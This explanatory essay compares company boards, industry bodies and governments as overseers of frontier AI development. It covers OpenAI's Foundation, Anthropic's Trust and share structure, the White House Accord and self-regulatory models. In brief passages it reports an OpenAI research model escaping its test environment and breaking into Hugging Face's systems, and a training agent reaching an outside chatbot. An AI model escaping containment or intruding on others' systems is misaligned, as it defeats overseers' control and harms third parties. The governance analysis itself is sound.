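# Who Should Decide the Pace and Safety of Frontier AI: Company Boards, Industry Bodies, Governments or International Institutions

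## What is decided, and who decides now

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable when it is built. Few companies build them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the main AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. All three have written their own rules for which model abilities require which safeguards. All three also answer to a board of directors, a small group of people, most with other jobs, who have the final formal say over what the company does.

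That arrangement came under strain in 2026. In July an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By the end of November the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for common rules on how fast, or how far, the technology should advance. Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation and OpenAI's wants industry-wide limits, so neither proposal leaves the decision to each company's board.

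### Four decisions

A company makes at least four decisions in going ahead with a model, months apart and often through different people. People who argue about AI governance often speak of these as one choice.

The earliest decision is whether to start or enlarge a training run. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, the model picks up its basic abilities from a large body of data, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. A company can hold back either stage. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had held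 back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A company can use a model internally long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside the sealed research environment, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

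Release is the decision that outsiders notice. It sharply increases the number and variety of users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

The last decision is whether to pause, which means halting work already under way, usually on incomplete evidence and after spending a good deal of money. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked out how an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. Companies are careful about the word "pause". Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's six-week delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. Amodei adds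 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Slowing down differs from pausing partly in scope, since smaller research projects at Anthropic continued through the delay.

Starting or enlarging a training run is a pace decision, because it determines how fast capability grows. Release is mainly a safety decision, because the model already exists and somebody has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for the people who will get it. Whether a pause is a pace or a safety decision depends on what it interrupts, and its motive and effect can differ. For example, OpenAI stopped work in September for safety and security reasons, but the stoppage affected pace.

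Using a new model internally is a safety decision, because the model can now access live systems, and also a pace decision, because it can help to build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a rule to address pace. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that raises the state of the art, its researchers may not use that model to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They may use it for security and safety work in the meantime, once they have confirmed that it is safe to run internally. Amodei describes the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own code, design and training without people taking part.

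### Slowing release and slowing development

"Pacing" AI can therefore mean two different policies. An opinion piece in the Observer argues for the milder one, under which laboratories would keep developing models at full speed and investment in chips and data centres would continue, but each new model would be thoroughly tested before its public release. This follows the example of the drug industry, where companies routinely invent dangerous compounds but must put drugs through trials before selling them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that set off much of the debate, goes further and asks companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up.

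The drug analogy works for harm caused by customers' use of a model, such as when a criminal uses it to write an exploit. It works much less well for harm that starts in the laboratory, because a model, unlike a compound in a freezer, can act on its own. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. A test at the point of release would therefore never have applied to it.

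Controlling only the release of models would also do little to slow the growth of their capabilities, because a company can use its own models to speed up its research without selling them to anyone. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself.

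A six-week delay makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to work on safety. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, that more than 100 others will follow, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the results by January. For now, Anthropic itself decides whether the results are good enough.

### What a board of directors does

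A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and oversees the executives who run the company day to day. Boards typically meet several times a year, work from papers that executives prepare, and leave detailed matters to committees of a few directors.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are all incorporated in the US state of Delaware, where directors have two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts seldom second-guess a business decision, even one that turned out badly, if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith. So a board that delayed a model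 after a serious review would probably have less to fear from judges than from investors, employees and competitors.

In an ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet, directors serve the long-run interests of the stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI Group PBC, the company through which OpenAI does business.

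People disagree about how much room that gives a board. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argued that Anthropic's directors could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if they openly expected a massive loss of shareholder value, provided they had used a reasonable process to weigh it. This is a forum comment, not a legal opinion, but it fits the wording of the Delaware statute. The statute allows a board to show restraint but does little to compel it. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue them for neglecting the public purpose. Anthropic has also had public stockholders since 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading after an offering that raised about $81 billion.

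Very little of a frontier company's daily work reaches the board. Staff choose training data, build test environments, adjust the filters that block dangerous requests and sort through alarms. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, assigns internal teams to identify risks, run the tests, investigate incidents and work out what the company must report to the authorities. The only item it explicitly sends to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is a material change to the framework itself.

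### Who signs for a release

Companies set out these procedures in documents called safety frameworks. The frameworks began as voluntary promises but now have some legal weight. Companies can use them to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A release decision starts near the bottom of the organisation and moves up.

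At OpenAI, the process begins with the staff who evaluate the model. They run automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. A reassuring result can help rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, but a worrying one does not prove that it has, so staff add evidence from human experts who attack the model and from outside testers. They treat the abilities they find as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may later reveal more. A head of preparedness leads the technical side, according to a job advertisement reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

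The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI safety leaders from several departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce severe risks far enough, and it can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can delay or halt a model. A second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk in the European Union.

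The formal checks in the same framework come late. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. It must also have them during development only if the model reaches the level above, Critical, and this applies whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was already preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August.

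Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published version 3.0 in February 2026 and last updated the policy's web page on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). The central document is now the Risk Report, in which the company sets out the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the report covers both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger Anthropic adds by going ahead, given what other developers are already doing. A model adds less danger if three rivals already sell one with the same dangerous skill. When the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. GovAI describes this as a commitment for special cases.

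Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer below the board, a post it committed to maintaining in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under that version, since replaced, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names committees, while the other two name officers. In the February 2025 version, when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, the response plan went for approval to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, a list that does not include Alphabet's board.

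Outsiders have found these chains hard to follow. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and the researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive whose job is managing risk was zero. The researchers graded companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Even so, low marks for governance are harder to excuse than low marks for the science of measuring risk, because other industries worked out long ago how to record who approves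 a decision.

Companies document decisions about training and internal use even less. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a single judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable can clear a model for continued development, internal use and deployment. Amodei would like the law to require a separate risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model, begins using one internally, or releases one.

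### Five questions

Moving any of these decisions out of the company, or to a different body within it, raises the same five questions.

One question is whether the people who decide have the expertise to follow disagreements among specialists or must take somebody's word. The evidence on a single model may cover software exploits, virology and the reliability of the company's own monitoring, and specialists will disagree about it.

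They also have to be willing to stop. OpenAI's leaders cite the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The executives who approve a release must answer for that disadvantage, while directors, regulators and diplomats face other pressures.

Expertise does not guarantee timely information. A board learns what executives report to it, after the test team and the advisory group have finished their work, and a body outside the company may learn it later or never. OpenAI has recently given four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, a step it links to the voluntary White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what the evaluators may examine and publish, but mentions no power to block a model.

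A company board is plainly weakest in its reach, since it binds only one company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises a statement in which OpenAI's leaders point out that, when the company paused, it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A body with authority over every developer would solve that problem, though it would probably have less direct access to the test results.

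In the same statement, OpenAI's leaders say that society should decide how far a superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. But society does not choose the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. If the public has the right to decide, somebody still has to specify which body may decide on its behalf, and how people who disagree could overrule that body.

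## The case for company boards

Defenders of company boards make a practical argument, which does not depend on the public having elected the directors. They argue that a board has better access to the facts than any outsider, can act on the same day, has legal power over the people who build the model, and can be designed by its founders to put a mission ahead of profit. Almost any company board has the first three advantages, but very few put a mission first. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built an unusual structure to do this.

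Directors are close to the facts, so they can ask for test results, or call in the engineer who produced them, without a subpoena. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put some of this access in writing. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, may observe every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the Trust. The company may refuse a request in order to protect confidential customer information, or when the effort would plainly exceed the benefit.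 The people who hold these rights still have to know what to ask for.

A board can also act quickly, because it can meet by telephone in an afternoon. Public authorities often take much longer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, took about a year to review OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Speed matters in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend.

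A board has more direct legal power over a training run than a regulator does, because its decisions reach the staff as instructions from their employer. A regulator has to order the company to stop the run, and may then have to go to court.

Anthropic set out the argument for a special kind of board in 2023, when it announced the Trust. The argument starts from externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them. The general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot bargain, although it would suffer if a model threatened national security. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic concluded that ordinary boards serve the public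 worse as externalities grow, and it thought AI's might be the largest yet. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to show restraint but did not make them answer to the public, so Anthropic changed who elects them.

Economists usually treat externalities as a reason for governments to tax or regulate. Anthropic did not dispute this, but said laws and social norms had not yet caught up with AI. By this reasoning, a well-designed board fills the gap until legislation arrives, so Amodei can consistently defend his company's structure while asking for new laws.

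Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic therefore expected the Trust to stay out of everyday commercial strategy and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that executives have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. But if staying ahead is necessary for safety, directors will always have a mission-based reason to keep developing AI, and a board that puts the mission first may not be much more willing to stop than one that puts profit first.

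### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and a nonprofit still controls it. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, holds a special class of shares, Class N, in OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. These shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, however much of the company it owns. It owned 26 per cent when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, estimates that later fundraising may have reduced this to about 22 per cent.

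The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the company's own board cannot abolish it. It reviews how the company handles safety and security when developing and deploying models, and it has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in that area. It can delay or halt a model, or demand further safeguards.

The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) requires OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to make directors consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Unlike directors of other public benefit corporations, OpenAI Group's directors therefore may not consider stockholders' financial interests, or any other interest,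 when they decide whether a model is safe enough.

It is uncertain how far the rule reaches. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do and decide. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks the category excludes, and it has not published the contract that contains the committee's approval right. The category clearly covers holding back a release, but it might not cover enlarging a training run, the decision that does most to set the pace, unless the committee takes it up.

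The rule comes from the bargain that allowed OpenAI to restructure. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed no objection from those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Together, the two states secured 20 concessions. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, but they made those powers much harder for OpenAI to withdraw quietly.

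Under the agreements, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- merge, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or create any new class of stock that votes for directors;
- amend its charter in a way that harms the Foundation as the holder of Class N shares.

The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own Class N rights. The company must give the Foundation staff and resources free of charge, keep a majority of independent directors and report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Leaders of both bodies must meet the attorney general's office regularly, and the attorneys general can retain experts at the Foundation's expense.

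In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, and Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. David Vélez runs the bank Nubank, Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, and Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Paul Nakasone is a former army general who led US Cyber Command. The rest were Kolter, Nicole Seligman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nine of the ten were largely supervising themselves. The agreements addressed this overlap by requiring at least two directors, one of them the committee's chair, to sit only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

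OpenAI met that requirement in September, shortly before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, so he has served in both of the structures that defenders cite.

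He also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. There he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. These recusals do not limit his work for OpenAI, whose committee gains a specialist, but they deprive the government of his help with the evaluations he knows best.

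### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic has no parent charity, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose main right is to elect and remove certain directors. These shares carry no claim on profits and no vote on most other matters, though the Trust must receive advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company.

Anthropic phased in the Trust's right to elect directors. From 2023 the Trust could choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks on it become more important as its effects on society grow. The slow start also left time to correct mistakes in an untried design.

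The Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Anthropic listed seven directors at the time. The Trust chose Narasimhan, Jay Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three are Dario Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and chairs the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director.

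The Trust is designed to have five voting trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so colleagues must reconsider every member each year. Anthropic (2026) reports that in January 2026 the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and two founding trustees left. Neil Buddy Shah, who has worked in global health, chairs the group.

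The body is legally a Delaware purpose trust, whose trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, which is also the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce this aim, and lets groups of stockholders do so if they have held a large enough stake for long enough. It gives the public no such right, and no public official has a role like that of the two attorneys general at OpenAI. Anthropic's directors are also not required to consider only the mission, so stockholders' returns still count when they decide whether a model is safe.

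The Trust also cannot give orders. It cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only replace directors with others who might dismiss him. The Trust is therefore slower than OpenAI's committee, which can delay a release itself, but the Trust's influence may be broader because a board majority can stop a training run as well as a release.

Stockholders have always had a way to change the Trust. Under the 2023 rules, they and the trustees could amend it by agreement. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the board could also amend it without the stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power.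 Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their public accounts. This worried outsiders because a few large investors might have been able to assemble the votes.

### What the share offerings change

The Trust kept its main power after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 and still elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). But Anthropic also created a second centre of power. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, describes a single Class F share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. The seven co-founders control this share through a company called Founder LLC, where each continuing founder has one vote (Financial Express, *Anthropic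 IPO*), so four of them can direct a majority of the stockholder vote.

The investors who bought shares in November hold Class A stock, with one vote per share. Together with the other Class A holders they have 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy, so they cannot elect a single director against the founders' wishes. Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote. (They have nothing to do with the Class N shares at OpenAI.)

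Defenders would say that a safety-minded board needs exactly this insulation. Anthropic warned investors before the offering that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, which should make it harder for them to complain later that they weren't warned. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message reported in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

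The same arrangement protects the founders from the Trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on a narrow set of matters. If that reading is right, outside investors are now less likely to dismantle the Trust, but the people best placed to do so include the executives whom its directors supervise. Most Nasdaq-listed companies must also leave nominations for the board to independent directors, but Anthropic uses an exemption for companies with a controlling stockholder to seat Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

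The founders' control would end after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Class F and Class E shares would then disappear without payment, and the Trust would become the dominant voter. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. According to thezvi, Anthropic expects the singularity, the point at which AI begins to advance faster than people can follow, well before the founders' control ends.

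OpenAI is not yet a public company, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be one in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter by September, but it has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive an offering. The agreements offer some protection. For instance, OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to copy Anthropic's founder share, because that share votes for directors. However, nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI board that would request the approval.

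### Boards that answer to a founder

Google, Meta and SpaceX have nothing like the Foundation or the Trust. Their boards look conventional, but founders hold the deciding votes at each company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of control at Meta, where he is also chief executive and chairs the board. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, sold shares to the public in June 2026 in an offering that concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

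A board in this position has the usual formal powers, but directors who want to restrain a controlling founder know that the founder can vote them out. In practice, the founder is therefore likely to decide what to do about a dangerous model. This could favour caution, because a founder who cannot lose a stockholder vote can accept a costly delay that would get an ordinary chief executive dismissed. But that depends entirely on what the founder wants, and nothing in these companies' structures requires directors to put safety before returns. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise child safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times notes, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject.

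Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, partly likens Anthropic to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies. Anthropic's founders can also outvote everybody else on ordinary matters. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, however, they have to agree among themselves, and they face a board whose majority they did not elect. OpenAI has no founder with a controlling vote. Altman is one director among many, and the Foundation can remove him from the company's board.

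### Are the designs untested?

The most common criticism of both structures is that they don't constrain the companies in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

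One reply is that this new combination is made of established parts. Delaware courts have long dealt with shares that carry unequal voting rights, and purpose trusts have their own statute. A family trust has for decades elected most of the New York Times Company's directors through a special class of stock, partly to protect the newspaper's independence. These precedents suggest that the documents would hold up in court. They are weaker evidence of whether trustees would use their power against a popular chief executive in the middle of a race, since newspapers seldom face that situation.

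Anthropic instead accepts the charge. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment, said it was not ready to recommend it to others, and included the phased start and the failsafe because it expected to have made mistakes. That is a sensible way to introduce a new institution. But a clause that lets people correct mistakes also lets them remove a check that has become inconvenient, and the only difference between the two is their motive.

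Defenders of company boards can also argue that the alternatives are no better tested. No regulator or treaty organisation has a long record of stopping frontier models, and a new one would need years to hire people and establish its powers. This is a fair argument against abolishing the boards' role at once. It does not show that boards should have the final say, because a government could add its own check and leave theirs in place.

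There is now a little evidence from OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback, which answers part of Weissman's objection. Six months earlier, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. In September Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's review, which rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases but "potentially noncompliant" on giving the Foundation enough staff and resources. The review found no public sign that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company.

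## The case for industry bodies

When one company's board holds back a model, its competitors can carry on. An industry body would have developers agree on rules that bind all of them, so that a company loses less by being careful. In July 2026 the leading laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

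Supporters also argue that developers know more about their models than any government does. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) notes that regulators of complicated technologies tend to defer to the companies they regulate, because the companies understand the technology better. He adds that government agencies are slow to adopt new tools and often short of money, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The bureau had outdated computer systems and too little funding, even though both parties supported its work. Ball accepts that governments can hire experts, as the British and American AI safety institutes had done.

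The third argument is that industry bodies can change rules faster than governments can. Several laws and bills used numerical thresholds to define a frontier model. According to Ball, many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. An industry body could correct a mistake like that in weeks. California's SB 813, a law on AI auditing, passed a Senate committee in April 2025 and reached the governor in September 2026. It gave officials until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors, though the governor has since brought that deadline forward to May 2027.

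### The White House Accord

The industry's main joint commitment took much less time. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has about one page of text. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

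1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
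4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

CNA reported that the companies met Trump administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House was less definite about the fourth layer, saying companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

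Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two favourable reports may have measured different things. The wording would also allow each of the six signatories to have its own set of minimum standards.

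The fourth layer also returns the final check to company boards. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, founders can replace the committee's members. The four layers cover only safety decisions and do not limit how fast a company may increase its models' capabilities.

The signatories disagree about how much more they need beyond the Accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord does at least commit founder-controlled companies such as Meta and xAI to hiring an outside auditor by a public deadline.

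### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already had its own body, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement on sharing information. Ball thinks a neutral private body suits this work because companies would worry that a regulator might use their secrets against them and that sharing secrets directly with competitors might break antitrust law.

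In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which an outsider copies a model by collecting its outputs. They were still unsure what they could lawfully tell one another, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. This shows that competitors can cooperate on security. But each company loses money when someone copies its model, so this is weak evidence that they would cooperate on something costly, such as delaying a release.

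The Forum cannot license or punish developers. Its membership also differs from the Accord's list of signatories. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed it but are not among the Forum members listed by Just Security, a law and policy journal.

### What makes self-regulation work elsewhere

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed setting up an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the White House's new AI task force may also let the industry form a self-regulatory organisation, which would set and enforce rules for its own members. Two such organisations in the United States, one in finance and one in nuclear power, get their members to comply in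 very different ways.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for stockbroking firms, inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's own rules reserve more board seats for people from outside the industry than for people from within it.

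The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no such legal power. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The companies' chief executives learn one another's grades, which embarrasses those whose plants do badly. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO can also put pressure on a company's leaders. After the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because it had found operators asleep on duty, INPO sharply criticised the owner's senior management. Early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chief executive announced his retirement.

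INPO is the more attractive model for AI because it needs no new law, but nuclear companies had advantages that AI companies lack. They mostly served separate regions, so they could help one another without losing customers. They also knew that an accident at one plant could close the others, and that a government regulator could shut a plant whose owner ignored INPO. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no American agency can routinely shut down a training run. Insurance would also put little pressure on developers, at least for the worst harms, since Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that a catastrophic AI incident could be uninsurable.

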